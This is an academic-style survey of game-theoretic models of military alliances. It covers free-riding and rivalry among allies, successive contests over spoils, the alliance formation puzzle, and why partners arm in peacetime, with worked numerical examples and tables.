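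The two allies carry equal burdens at K = 1/2, for any division of resources between them that satisfies the limits on spending. The stronger ally spends the larger percentage below that point, and the weaker one does above it. With an enemy that holds a quarter of all resources, K reaches 1/2 at θ = 1/3. With an enemy that holds more than half, K is above 1/2 even if the partners trust each other completely, so the weaker ally carries the heavier burden. Niou and Tan (2005) similarly found in *External Threat and Collective Action* that Olson's exploitation result need not hold once the size of the external threat depends on the players' own choices.

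Niou and Zeigler suggest that their result explains why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defence budgets as doubts grew about whether the United States and NATO would defend them. The example fits the model only loosely, because in the model the stronger ally attacks the weaker one if the alliance collapses, whereas the Baltic states worried about being abandoned.

### Does rivalry benefit anyone?

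It clearly hurts the enemy. With three equal players, the enemy's payoff falls from 0.309 when the allies trust each other to 0.198 when θ = 0.5. Niou and Zeigler attribute the loss to an arms race, in which the enemy has to spend more because the allies do. Their formula supports this only up to K = 1/2. Beyond that point the enemy cuts its arms because there is less left to win. At θ = 0.5 it spends exactly what it spent at θ = 0, so its losses there come from worse odds and a smaller prize.

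More surprisingly, Niou and Zeigler claim that some degree of rivalry also raises an ally's payoff, whatever its resources (Proposition 3). This is true for three equal players, but the gain is tiny. Each ally's payoff rises from 0.1235 at θ = 0 to 0.1250 at θ = 0.25, an increase of just over 1 per cent, and is back at 0.1235 by θ = 0.5. Any further rivalry leaves both allies worse off than full trust would.

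The gain is small because trusting allies already do nearly as well as they can. Their joint payoff is their chance of winning times what is left to win, or Q(1 − Q), which is largest when Q is one half, as it is for a single united country. Trusting allies have a 44 per cent chance of winning 56 per cent of all resources. Free-riding makes them less likely to win but also saves a good deal of output, so eliminating it can recover only the small net loss.

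Proposition 3 also does not hold in general. When the enemy has half of all resources and the two allies have a quarter each, a case the proposition covers, the allies' joint payoff peaks at θ = 0 and any rivalry reduces it. Niou and Zeigler's payoff formula gives each ally 0.125 under full trust and 0.124 at θ = 0.2. Rivalry can raise the allies' joint payoff only if the enemy is weaker than the two allies combined.

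Even then, one ally may lose. In the example with 0.46 and 0.29, a θ of one half raises the stronger ally's payoff by 21 per cent and lowers the weaker ally's by 17 per cent. The weaker ally does worse at every θ above zero than at θ = 0. The joint gain peaks at about 3 per cent, so rivalry here mostly transfers resources from the weaker partner to the stronger one.

Other models give reasons to doubt that more arms are good for an alliance. In *Defence Expenditures by Countries in Allied and Adversarial Relationships*, Bruce (1989) added the cost of an arms race to the standard account of alliances and found that a treaty to raise defence spending may leave the allies worse off. In *Defense Expenditures and Allied Cooperation*, Ihori (2000) says it is well known that two allies and their adversary may all lose when the allies cooperate, but finds that cooperation can be beneficial when each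 bloc has many members. Niou and Tan show that free-riding can benefit everyone when both sides are groups.

If the enemy is also an alliance, it can overcome its own free-riding, and the two sides' gains cancel out. Bloch reports that when two groups of equal size choose how to share the prize, each rewards members by effort to improve its odds, yet both would be better off if both divided it equally. If allies on each side fear one another, the effect should be much the same, with more arms on each side and little change in the odds.

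### What happens when the allies' arms no longer add up

Niou and Zeigler present the rise in Q_A/Q as a rise in the alliance's chance of success, but Q_A includes both allies' arms even when they are fighting each other. The 56 per cent at θ = 0.5 is the chance that the enemy loses, whether to a united alliance or to a single ally. The alliance will have collapsed half the time, so the chance that it stays united and wins is only 28 per cent. An individual ally also cares about being on the winning side. With three equal players, the chance of that falls from 44 per cent at θ = 0 to 42 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 33 per cent at θ = 1.

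The model also sets decisiveness, a, at 1, so two separate armies have the same combined chance against the enemy as one army of the same total size, and unity has no military value. If a were 2 and the players kept the arms that the model gives for θ = 0.5, a united alliance would beat the enemy 61 per cent of the time, while one of two divided allies would do so only 44 per cent of the time. The average, 52 per cent, is still better than the 39 per cent that trusting allies would manage with their smaller arsenals. The players would choose different arms if a were 2, so these figures are only indicative, but they suggest that the enemy can still be worse off when contests are more decisive.

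More seriously, the model omits the strength that former allies would use up in fighting each other. If a collapse destroyed more than 60 per cent of the allies' arms before the enemy had to face them, rivalry would help an enemy at θ = 0.5, which would win more often than against a trusting alliance. The insurance premium does not depend on this result, because each ally still needs guns in case of a collapse.

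Adding the allies' arms together may be the wrong way to measure their common defence, even while the alliance holds. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, assume that defence against a common enemy is only as good as the smallest contribution. Under this rule, a strong ally's extra guns would add nothing to the common defence but could still threaten its partner. Fear would be useful mainly where it makes the weaker ally arm. In the example with 0.46 and 0.29, it raises that ally's arms from less than 1 per cent to 13 per cent of all resources.

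### What a collapse costs, and who would want one

When equally armed allies have equal resources, each expects the same payoff whether the alliance holds or collapses (0.1235 at θ = 0.5). If it collapses, each ally loses its partner's protection but gains a chance to take its partner's output, and the two effects exactly offset each other. The claim that rivalry can benefit allies depends on this exact offset, which is hard to believe of any real war between allies.

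Suppose a collapse destroys a fraction d of the remaining output, whoever wins. If everyone can adjust their arms, Niou and Zeigler's formulas imply that the gain for equal allies disappears at every θ once d exceeds one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. The premium remains, but it is smaller because a collapse leaves less to fight over. With d = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, each ally spends 40 per cent of its resources on arms instead of 46.

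Evidence from civil wars also suggests that collapse is harmful. *In the Shadow of Rivalry* (Zeigler, 2013) examined rebel alliances between 1944 and 2001. Rebel victory was more likely when an alliance had internal rivalry, as the model would suggest, but so was a return to war, however the original war had ended. The link with victory may not be causal, since rebels who distrust each other might ally mainly against governments that already look beatable.

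A further assumption is that θ is fixed, so neither ally's arming makes a collapse more or less likely. In practice, partners watch each other's armies. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of collapse equals the fraction of its resources that each ally spends on arms. Fear of a collapse then leads to more arming, and more arming to greater fear, until the probability and the fraction both settle at 44 per cent. They rise no further because even a certain collapse would lead each ally to spend only 67 per cent of its resources on arms. Neither of two equal allies would disarm a little to calm the other, since neither loses anything from a collapse. If a collapse were destructive, they would have a reason to arm less, and the premium would be smaller. The premium would be larger if a well-armed ally could deter its partner from breaking the alliance.

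Unequal allies would disagree about θ. In the example with 0.46 and 0.29, once both have armed for θ = 0.5, the weaker ally can expect 0.087 if the alliance holds and 0.110 if it collapses, because a collapse gives it a chance to seize its rich partner's output. The stronger ally can expect 0.161 if the alliance holds and 0.138 if it collapses. If either could influence θ, the weaker ally would therefore break the alliance. This is another instance of the paradox of power, and it depends on the same fragile assumptions.

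### Could an ally change sides?

Niou and Zeigler rule out new coalitions after a collapse, but they ask whom a player would choose as a partner beforehand. They conclude that it is better to bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies. Bandwagoning means joining the strongest player, and balancing means joining a weaker one against it.

Their formulas support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. In one example, two players have 0.3 each and the third has 0.4. A small player gets 0.123 by balancing with the other small player, even at a θ of 0.5, but only 0.107 by bandwagoning with the large player at a θ of 0.25, because a large partner leaves the small one to do much of the arming. Niou and Zeigler say that the choice flips when θ is 0.95 with the small partner and 0.05 with the large one. But the payoff formula gives 0.113 for balancing and 0.111 for bandwagoning,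 so the small player should still balance. Bandwagoning is better in this comparison only if θ with the large partner is below about 0.02.

Contrary to their suggestion, the formulas imply that with three equal players the enemy usually has no incentive to win over one of the allies. It benefits so much from the allies' free-riding that it does better alone than in any alliance unless θ between the other two exceeds about 0.9. Nor can it gain by bribing an ally once everyone has armed. At θ = 0.5, the enemy and one ally can together expect 72 per cent of the remaining output whether the alliance holds or the ally changes sides, so one of them would lose whatever the enemy offered.

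This result also depends on setting decisiveness at 1. If a = 2 and the arms stay the same, the enemy and one ally can together expect 70 per cent of the remaining output while the alliance holds, and 87 per cent if the ally defects. The enemy could then offer the ally part of the difference and still gain. Each ally would have to guard against facing both of the others at once, which is worse than the three-way fight that Niou and Zeigler describe as their most pessimistic case.

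## Does the coming fight over the spoils weaken the common effort?

The Soviet Union and the United States fought Nazi Germany together although both knew their interests were flatly opposed, and the Cold War followed their victory. In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) cite them as partners who put off their own conflict until they had dealt with a common opponent. Esteban and Sákovics also mention the French, Mexican and Russian revolutions, where the winning coalitions broke up and the conflict continued.

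In Niou and Zeigler's dual-use model, allies who expect such a break arm more heavily, which hurts the enemy. Models of successive contests usually imply the opposite. In the models of Katz and Tokatlidu (1996) and Wärneryd (1998), two groups compete for a prize, and then the members of the winning group compete for it among themselves.

### Two allies against one opponent

The simplest case has two allies, one opponent and a fixed prize of 1. Each unit of effort costs one unit, and decisiveness is 1 in both contests. Economists solve such models by backward induction. They first work out what the allies would do after a victory, then use this to find what winning is worth to the allies beforehand.

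Suppose the allies have won and now fight each other for the prize. If they spend x₁ and x₂, the first ally's payoff is

x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

If the prize is worth 1, each ally spends 1/4 in equilibrium. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect a net gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Together, the allies spend half the value of what they have won on fighting over it.

Now go back to the contest with the opponent. Let s be an ally's stake, the net amount that it expects from a victory. If Y is the allies' total external effort and z is the opponent's effort, the payoffs are

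ally i: s · Y/(Y + z) − yᵢ

opponent: z/(Y + z) − z

Each party stops where one more unit of effort would add exactly 1 to its expected winnings:

ally: sz/(Y + z)² = 1

opponent: Y/(Y + z)² = 1

Together these give Y = sz, so the alliance's chance of winning is

s/(1 + s)

If the allies agree beforehand on an equal split and keep to it, s is 1/2 and they have a one-in-three chance of beating the opponent. If they will instead fight each other over the prize, s is 1/4 and their chance falls to one in five. Their total external effort drops from 0.11 to 0.04. The opponent also cuts its effort, from 0.22 to 0.16, because an alliance that tries less hard takes less effort to beat.

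### How much of the loss is due to rivalry?

A single party with the allies' combined interests would have a stake of 1 and an even chance of winning. Konishi and Pan (2019), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, give two reasons an alliance does worse. The later contest between the allies consumes part of the prize, and even allies who share the prize equally have an incentive to free-ride on each other's effort. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* (2011) calls these the hold-up problem and the free-rider problem.

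Rivalry alone does exactly as much damage as free-riding alone. Either one lowers the allies' chance of defeating the enemy from 50 to 33 per cent, and both together lower it to 20. Rivalry looks less harmful only if it is counted second, as the drop from 33 to 20. If a joint command sets both allies' external effort, free-riding ends but the later fight still takes place. That fight will use up half the spoils, so the allies' joint stake is 1/2 and their chance is one in three.

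A united side has odds of 1 to 1 of beating the common enemy. Free-riding halves those odds to 1 to 2, and the later fight over the spoils halves them again to 1 to 4.

Sharing the prize among m allies divides the alliance's odds of winning by m, and a later fight over it divides them by m again. Bloch gives each ally's stake as 1/m of the prize if they split it equally and 1/m² if they fight over it later, because the fight uses up all but 1/m of the prize. Against one opponent, the alliance's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + m) with an equal split and 1/(1 + m²) with a later fight. Five allies win 17 per cent of the time if they have agreed on an equal split beforehand and 4 per cent if they have not.

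Partners may also settle part of the division. If a fixed rule covers everything except the insecure share γ, the later fight uses up k/m of the prize, where k is the rivalry pressure, aγ(m − 1). Each ally's stake is then (m − k)/m². With a = 1, the alliance's chances are:

| Insecure share of the spoils (γ) | 2 allies | 5 allies | 10 allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 16% | 8% |
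| 0.5 | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 1% |

If allies agree in advance how to divide nine tenths of the spoils, they recover nearly everything they would otherwise lose through rivalry. The agreement does not reduce free-riding, which on its own leaves ten allies with a one in eleven chance of defeating the common enemy.

These figures assume that the opponent is united and that the allies have to divide the prize. If the other side consists of r members who will also fight over the prize, the alliance's chance is r²/(m² + r²), which is one half when both sides have the same number of members. Bloch's general model also covers prizes that every member can enjoy in full, such as safety from the enemy. Each ally's stake is then 1, and the alliance has an even chance however many members it has. Free-riding still lowers that chance, since five allies under a joint command would win five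 times out of six, but the allies have nothing to fight over afterwards. If half of the prize is common safety and five allies will fight over the other half, their chance is 34 per cent. The common effort therefore suffers much less when the enemy threatens everyone's survival than when its defeat mainly brings plunder.

### The alliance formation puzzle

When three contestants fight separately for a prize, each wins a third of the time and expects a payoff of 0.11. If two of them ally but will fight each other over the prize later, each ally's expected payoff falls to 0.03, while the outsider's rises to 0.64. With six contestants, the outsider loses 83 per cent of the time when all fight separately, but only 4 per cent of the time when the other five ally.

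The economist Kai Konrad called this the paradox of alliance formation. Allying is a disadvantage in these models because a party that fights alone and wins keeps the whole prize, whereas allies that win must then compete with each other for it. If an enemy's attack forces several parties to fight on the same side, they can't avoid the two handicaps by staying apart.

The puzzle remains even if effort gets more expensive the more a party supplies, which lets two allies produce the same total at lower cost by sharing the burden. Esteban and Sákovics assume that costs rise with the square of effort. The alliance then does better than it would if each unit of effort cost the same, but its members still do worse than if they fought separately. Three equally strong players expect 0.222 each if they fight separately. In an alliance with a later fight, the partners expect 0.151 each and the outsider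 0.412. By Esteban and Sákovics's formulas, an equal split agreed beforehand would give each partner 0.219, so almost the entire loss comes from the coming fight.

Making one partner much stronger than the other does not help either. Esteban and Sákovics calculated payoffs numerically for all distributions of power among three players and found none in which two players would both want to ally. The partners' combined payoff is always lower than if they had fought separately, so neither could bribe the other to join. Esteban and Sákovics also considered two equally strong players who partly value each other's victory. An alliance still makes both worse off unless their interests coincide completely, and the outsider gains more the further apart the partners' interests are.

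People in laboratory experiments don't always hold back in this way. *Brothers in Arms* (2010) reports that expected internal conflict did not discourage allies' effort, but *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2012) finds that alliances were less successful when an internal fight was more likely. The models by themselves also don't account for the many alliances that do form, and economists have proposed several explanations.

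### Small budgets

Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, argue that budget limits of intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile. Their model, as Bloch describes it, has one strong player and two equally weak ones. No player can spend more than its budget in either contest, and whoever spends more is certain to win, which is the extreme case of high decisiveness.

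Suppose the prize is worth 1, the strong player has 0.3 and the two weak players have 0.2 each. If all three fight separately, the strong player can outspend either rival, and the weak players can expect nothing. Together the weak players have 0.4, enough to outspend the strong player. When they later fight each other over the prize, each can spend at most 0.2, so at least 0.6 of its value remains. They also spend at most 0.3 to outspend the strong player, which leaves at least 0.15 for each.

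The weak players' combined budget must exceed the strong player's, or they could not rely on beating it, and all three budgets together must be less than the prize. If budgets were unlimited, two equal allies would on average spend the entire value of the prize fighting each other, so defeating the enemy would be worth nothing to them. Small budgets work like a disarmament agreement by limiting how much the allies can spend on that fight.

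The explanation is more convincing for rivalry than for free-riding. In Bloch's account, the allies pool their efforts and choose a common level against the enemy, so neither can leave the work to the other. The account also requires the allies to be too poor to destroy what they have won, which is an unlikely condition for states that have just defeated a great power.

Fixed budgets can help in a different way if each ally has its own front. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) describes games in which two players fight separate contests against a common adversary, and both can win more if one gives part of its budget to the other. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) uses a closely related game to compare ways for such players to cooperate.

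An ally can gain by giving forces to its partner, because the adversary then moves some of its own forces away from the giver's front. In a General Lotto game, a player with budget x who faces a larger force y on a front can expect to win x/(2y) of its value, and one who faces a smaller force can expect 1 − y/(2x). Suppose the adversary has 100 units, the allies have 80 and 10, and the two fronts are equally valuable. The adversary does best by sending about 72 units against the stronger ally and 28 against the weaker. If the stronger ally gives 5 units to the weaker, the adversary moves about 5 of its own to the weaker ally's front. The stronger ally's expected share of its front rises from 55.2 to 55.7 per cent, and the weaker ally's from 18 to 22 per cent. Each ally keeps what it wins on its own front, so they have no common spoils to fight over.

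### Efforts that work better together

An alliance might also be stronger than the sum of its parts. Skaperdas explored this in 1998 with players whose strength is fixed, so nobody can free-ride. Bloch shows that in this setting an alliance makes no difference when decisiveness is 1. If two of three equal players ally, they win two thirds of the time, and each ends up with the prize a third of the time, as if they had fought separately.

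If decisiveness is 2, doubling a force quadruples its weight in the contest. Two equal allies then beat the third player 80 per cent of the time, so each has a 40 per cent chance of the prize. If decisiveness is 0.5, the same alliance lowers each ally's chance to 29 per cent. Skaperdas's general condition is that the combined force must count for more than the two forces would separately.

Such an alliance can make a weaker player more likely to win than the strongest. Bloch takes an example from Tan and Wang's study of similar contests, in which the players have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the decisiveness is 2. When the two weaker players ally, the middle player wins 50 per cent of the time, the strongest 42 per cent and the weakest 8 per cent.

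Esteban and Sákovics object that this result does not survive once players choose their own effort, since free-riding can wipe out the advantage of size. Konishi and Pan let players choose, and ask how far the allies' efforts would have to complement each other to make up for both handicaps. If the members of an alliance contribute e₁, e₂ and so on, their joint effort is

(e₁^(1−σ) + e₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

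When σ = 0, efforts simply add up. The higher σ is, the more one member's effort adds to the value of another's. From Konishi and Pan's equilibrium condition, the chance that m allies beat one opponent works out at

1/(1 + m^((2−3σ)/(1−σ)))

For two allies this is one in five when σ = 0, one in three when σ = 1/2, and one in two when σ = 2/3. Konishi and Pan find that alliances form only when σ is moderate. If σ is low, members leave to fight alone. If it is high, everyone wants to join the largest alliance, until no outside enemy is left and all fight each other. For three players, their formulas imply that alliances form only when σ is between about 0.705 and 0.75.

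That requirement is demanding, because at σ = 0.705 two allies who contribute one unit each have more than ten times the force of a single player who contributes one unit, and more than five times the sum of their separate efforts. Air support and ground troops help each other a good deal, but hardly that much. The upper limit matters less for an imposed enemy, which can't apply to join.

Internal rivalry can also affect the common effort differently when members' efforts are complementary. *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry* (Choi, Chowdhury and Kim, 2014) studies two groups of two, whose members fight each other and the other group at the same time. Internal conflict is more severe between members of equal strength, because in an unequal pair the weak member has little chance of winning and the strong one needs little effort to win. Yet if efforts are highly complementary,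 the group with the more severe internal conflict may put more effort into the outside contest.

How much each member contributes depends on what it can expect to keep. Equals can each expect half of the group's winnings. In a lopsided group, where one member can expect 80 per cent and the other 20, the weaker member has little reason to contribute. If the stronger member can make up for this, the group does not suffer and may even do better than a group of equals. But when the work needs both members, the weaker one's reluctance holds back the whole group. Severe rivalry between partners therefore does not prove that they are fighting the enemy badly.

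### Agreeing on the spoils in advance

Allies could avoid the later fight by agreeing beforehand on how to divide the prize, but they still free-ride if the split is equal. To remedy this, Boudreau and Sanders proposed dividing the prize in proportion to contributions. With ordinary costs, this recreates the three-way contest, in which the allies fight harder than is good for them because each also competes with its partner for a larger share.

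In 1991 Shmuel Nitzan proposed a rule under which the allies divide a fraction λ of the prize equally and the rest by contribution. For two allies and one opponent, the alliance's chance of winning is (2 − λ)/3, and the best choice is λ = 1/2. The alliance then wins half the time and each ally has an expected payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.111 if they divide the whole prize equally, divide it all by contribution, or fight separately.

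This is what a united side would achieve, because the incentive to free-ride on the half shared equally exactly cancels the incentive to overspend on the other half. The same fifty-fifty rule works for any number of allies against one opponent. Five allies would win half the time instead of 17 per cent of the time, without anyone directing them.

All of this assumes that the allies can observe each other's contributions and that their agreement still holds once the enemy is gone. At that point, a member who would do better by fighting has no reason in the model to honour a bargain about the spoils. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that an international organisation or a friendly superpower could enforce the rule, or that the partners might keep to it because they value the alliance beyond the present conflict. The basic model includes neither an authority above the allies nor a future in which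 they will need each other again.

A bargain may also hold because the alternative is worse. Konishi and Pan describe a model by Konrad and Wolfgang Leininger in which the members of a group make efficient efforts against an external enemy, and their leader then pays them peacefully. Everybody complies because the alternative is a wasteful internal fight. The threat of a later fight therefore supports the common effort, provided the leader can make side payments and the members expect one another to carry out the threat.

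Esteban and Sákovics reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper. If two parties can divide the prize without a fight, according to what each could have expected from one, they may form an alliance, at least against a third party much weaker than the two combined.

### When everybody joins a group

Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, argues that free-riding can be an advantage. Members of an alliance fight less hard than individuals do, and if this happens in every alliance, their chances of winning stay the same while everyone saves effort. The members of the winning alliance still have to fight each other over what they produce with the prize, but less effort goes into conflict overall.

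If ten people fight separately over a prize worth 1, each expects a payoff of 0.01. In two alliances of five, each expects 0.018, and in five pairs, 0.03. Pairs do better than fives because the later fight among the winners uses up more of the prize's value as the alliance grows. If members could commit to an equal split, fives would do better, with 0.09 each compared with 0.06 in pairs.

Wärneryd had already found that two successive contests waste less than a single contest among all the players. Even when two players ally against one, total spending falls from 67 to 30 per cent of the prize, but the opponent gains more than the total saved, so the allies end up worse off than in a single contest.

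An alliance member could still gain by leaving to fight alone if the others stayed together, but Garfinkel argues that they would not. Suppose four people form two pairs, and each person expects a payoff of 0.094. If one leaves, two individuals face the remaining pair. The pair's members have so little at stake that they give up and get nothing, while the two individuals can expect 0.25 each. The pair therefore breaks up too, and all four fight separately for an expected 0.063 each. Because this is less than 0.094, a member who foresees the breakup will not leave.

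This argument assumes that people are very farsighted and care only about where the process ends, not about what they could take along the way. Garfinkel concedes that it might seem ad hoc without an account of how one defection leads to the next. With three people no alliance is stable, and with larger numbers the largest alliance can have at most one more member than any other. Savings from grouping can thus explain rival blocs of similar size, but not why several parties would unite against a single opponent, since the savings come from everyone fighting less hard and a united opponent has no free-riding of its own.

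### What is left after the first contest?

Allies expect trouble from each other in both Niou and Zeigler's model and Esteban and Sákovics's. They respond by arming more in the first and fighting less in the second, because the models differ in what happens to the effort after the enemy has lost.

In the standard successive model, effort against the enemy does not carry over to the second contest, in which the allies fight over the spoils. They start that contest as equals, whatever each did in the first, and must exert new effort. An ally that fought hard against the enemy gains only the right to take part, and the effort it expects to spend in the second contest reduces the value of winning the first.

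Now suppose the allies' arms survive intact and decide the second contest too, with no chance to buy more. Ally i's chance of winning both contests is

Y/(Y + z) · yᵢ/Y = yᵢ/(Y + z)

When arms survive the fight against the enemy, the alliance wins two thirds of the time instead of one fifth. The allies would have the same combined chance in a contest of everyone against everyone, although here they still fight the enemy first and each other afterwards. Surviving arms have the same effect as Boudreau and Sanders's proportional rule but need no enforcement.

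Real cases should lie somewhere in between. Let φ be the probability that the second fight comes so soon that the allies have to use the arms they already hold. With probability 1 − φ they have time to start afresh. For two allies the alliance's chance of beating the enemy is then

(1 + 3φ)/(5 + φ)

At φ = 0.25 the alliance's chance of winning is one third, the same as with an agreed equal split, so rivalry no longer reduces it. At φ = 0.6 the chance is one half, the same as for a united side. A fairly modest probability that today's arms will matter in the later fight over the spoils is therefore enough to reverse the effect of rivalry on the common effort, though the allies still pay for the extra arms.

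The coming fight over the spoils does weaken the common effort when forces sent against the enemy are lost. Suppose two allies and their enemy each have one unit of forces, the enemy uses all of its unit, and the allies cannot get more. The forces the allies hold back will decide the later fight between them. If they had already settled how to divide the prize, they would send everything and win two thirds of the time. If they expect to fight over it, each sends only 37 per cent of its forces, and they win 42 per cent of the time. Each keeps the other 63 per cent to use against its partner, as the Chinese government kept troops around the Communist area.

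## Why do partners keep arms when they do not fight each other?

Partners may never use the forces they reserve for fighting each other. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, describe an armed peace, or cold war, as a settlement between adversaries who cannot trust each other enough to disarm. They point out that complete disarmament has been rare. Very few countries spend less than 1 per cent of their output on their armed forces, and the average in 2007 was about 2.5 per cent.

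Garfinkel and Syropoulos find two explanations in the literature for arming in peacetime. Arms can deter a rival from attacking, which protects what each side already has. They can also give a side leverage in negotiations over something both sides claim. The second motive applies even when everyone expects the negotiations to succeed.

### How arms set the terms of a settlement

Suppose two partners each have 100 units of resources, and can turn each unit into one unit of guns or butter. All the butter is open to dispute, decisiveness is 1, and a war between the partners would destroy 20 per cent of the butter. They first choose how many guns to make, then decide whether to fight or settle.

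If each partner makes 50 guns, they have 100 units of butter between them. A war would leave 80 units, and each partner would have an even chance of taking them all, so each would get 40 on average by fighting. Neither will settle for less, so Partner 1 can get anything from 40 to 60 units in a settlement. That range is as wide as the 20 units that war would destroy.

This range shifts when the partners change how many guns they hold. The last column below assumes that they divide the savings from avoiding war equally. *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015) uses the same rule.

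| Guns (partner 1, partner 2) | Butter to divide | Expected from war | Range for partner 1 | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 100 | 40, 40 | 40 to 60 | 50, 50 |
| 60, 40 | 100 | 48, 32 | 48 to 68 | 58, 42 |
| 25, 50 | 125 | 33, 67 | 33 to 58 | 46, 79 |

The third row shows why neither partner disarms alone. When partner 1 cuts its guns from 50 to 25, the partners have 25 more units of butter in total, but partner 2 gains 29 units and partner 1 loses 4.

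If war destroys a fraction d of the butter, partner 1's share under this rule is

(1 − d) · p₁ + d/2

This is Münster's sharing rule for two partners, with an insecure share of 1 − d. The prospect of destruction acts like a fixed rule covering the fraction d, because neither partner can threaten to take by force what the fighting would destroy. By the earlier formula, each partner puts (1 − d)/(2 − d) of its resources into arms.

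With d = 0.2, partners who settle each put 44 per cent of their resources into guns and end up with 56 units of butter. If they expected to fight, each would make 50 guns and expect 40 units of butter, compared with 100 if neither armed. Settling recovers only 16 of the 60 units that each partner would lose in a war. The other 44 still go into arms because the partners have already made their guns by the time they negotiate. If they divided the butter in proportion to their guns instead of splitting the savings, each would make 50 guns, as many as for a war.

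A common enemy can raise d, the share of output that partners would lose in a war with each other, because fighting each other exposes them to the enemy. If they would lose 80 per cent, the equal-savings rule implies that each puts 17 per cent of its resources into arms against the other. The share put into arms would rise again once the enemy was gone. Under division in proportion to guns, it would be 50 per cent whatever the enemy could do.

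### Why patience can lead to war

For any given stock of guns, settling leaves more to divide than fighting. Two partners who know this and can negotiate freely would never fight if they looked only at the present. In 2000 Garfinkel and Skaperdas showed how partners who also consider the future could choose war, even if they make no mistakes and know each other's strength. A settlement today divides only what is available today, and the partners must arm again to settle the next division. A war can give the winner a lasting advantage, or eliminate the loser and remove the need for future arms.

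Suppose, for example, that two equally strong partners contest a prize of 100 in each of two periods, and each spends 15 on arms in any period when both are present. War would destroy 20 per cent of the first prize. The winner would take the rest, then receive the whole second prize without arming, while the loser would get nothing in either period.

If they settle, each gets 50 − 15 = 35 in each period. If they fight in the first period, each can expect 40 − 15 = 25 then and 50 in the second, because each has an even chance of being the one that remains. War therefore lowers each partner's expected payoff by 10 now but raises it by 15 later. Let ρ be the value partners place on a unit in the next period relative to a unit now. War is better for both if 15ρ is greater than 10, so they fight if ρ is above 2/3.

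McBride and Skaperdas extend the argument to a dispute with no fixed end. The future is then worth ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much as a single period, and the partners in this example fight if ρ is above 0.4. If war destroyed 60 per cent of the first prize, they would never fight in a two-period dispute, but they would fight in one with no fixed end if ρ were above 2/3.

No payment from one partner to the other can prevent war in these cases, because the two together expect more from fighting than from settling. In the better-known explanation by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, a declining side attacks because the rising side cannot compensate it enough for its future losses. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, war can start even if the sides are identical and compensation is unlimited, because the expense of living beside an armed rival is enough to cause it.

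Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more highly. In their model, waste also rises with the parties' initial resources, the growth of those resources and the effectiveness of conflict.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the hope of lasting dominance helps explain why the First World War continued after trench warfare had made a quick victory implausible. They also note that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted over seven years on average, long enough for the sides to learn each other's strength. These cases make it harder to blame the fighting on ignorance alone, though they don't show that the saving on future arms kept it going.

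### When patience supports restraint

The usual result in the theory of repeated games is the opposite. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, and this threat deters cheating more if they care more about the future. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunism in laboratory games of this kind.

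Suppose the partners in the endless dispute agree to disarm, so each gets 50 per period. A partner that secretly arms and attacks can take the 80 units that survive. If the victim recovers and both return to an armed peace, the attacker gets 35 in every later period. The attacker therefore gains 30 now but loses 15 in each later period, so disarmament holds if ρ is at least 2/3.

Now suppose the attack eliminates the victim. The attacker gets 80 now and 100 in every later period, and nobody is left to punish it. Disarmament can't hold at any ρ, and greater patience makes the attack more attractive.

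The two results therefore depend on whether a defeated party can fight back later. McBride and Skaperdas report that the patience result survives if eliminating a rival takes a series of small victories instead of one. But Garfinkel and Syropoulos concede that the assumption of permanent control in their 2015 model "is not innocuous". If the loser could start another conflict, the winner might have to keep spending on arms, which could remove the reason for fighting.

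The models also treat the destructiveness of war as fixed. In *The Costs of Conflict*, destruction depends on how heavily the parties have armed, which makes cooperation more likely. A large arsenal uses up resources even in peacetime, but it also makes war more destructive.

None of these models includes a common enemy. Such an enemy would give partners another reason not to fight each other, because the winner would have to face it without a partner's help in every later period. Suppose that, in the example above, this reduced the winner's prize by 30 units per period, as much as the two partners would have spent on arms against each other. The prize would then be worth 70, and each partner could expect 35 per period after a war, the same as from settling. War would bring no future gain to offset the destruction, however patient the partners were. This reason for restraint would disappear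 once the enemy was defeated.

### When partners can do without arms

In a more complete peace, each partner would keep its own output and nobody would arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) derived conditions under which this unarmed peace can hold without the threat of future punishment. In their model, two parties choose their arms and decide on war or peace at the same time. If either chooses war, they fight over γ, the insecure share of their combined output.

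The danger is that one side secretly arms while the other keeps its word. Against an unarmed partner, a single gun is enough to win. Let r be a party's share of the two parties' total resources, and suppose war destroys a fraction d of all output, secure and insecure. As a fraction of total resources, the party gets

peace: r

surprise attack: (1 − d)[γ + (1 − γ)r]

The attacker takes all the insecure output and keeps its own secure output, but loses a fraction d of both. Peace is at least as good for the party if

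r ≥ (1 − d)γ / [d + (1 − d)γ]

Both parties must meet this condition, so unarmed peace is impossible if the required share is above one half. The table gives the smallest share each party must have.

| Output that war destroys (d) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 29% | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | 13% | 43% | impossible |
| 60% | 6% | 25% | 40% |

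Unarmed peace is easiest to sustain when war is very destructive, most output is secure and the parties have similar resources. The poorer party is more tempted to break that peace, since it risks less of its own output and can gain more of the other's.

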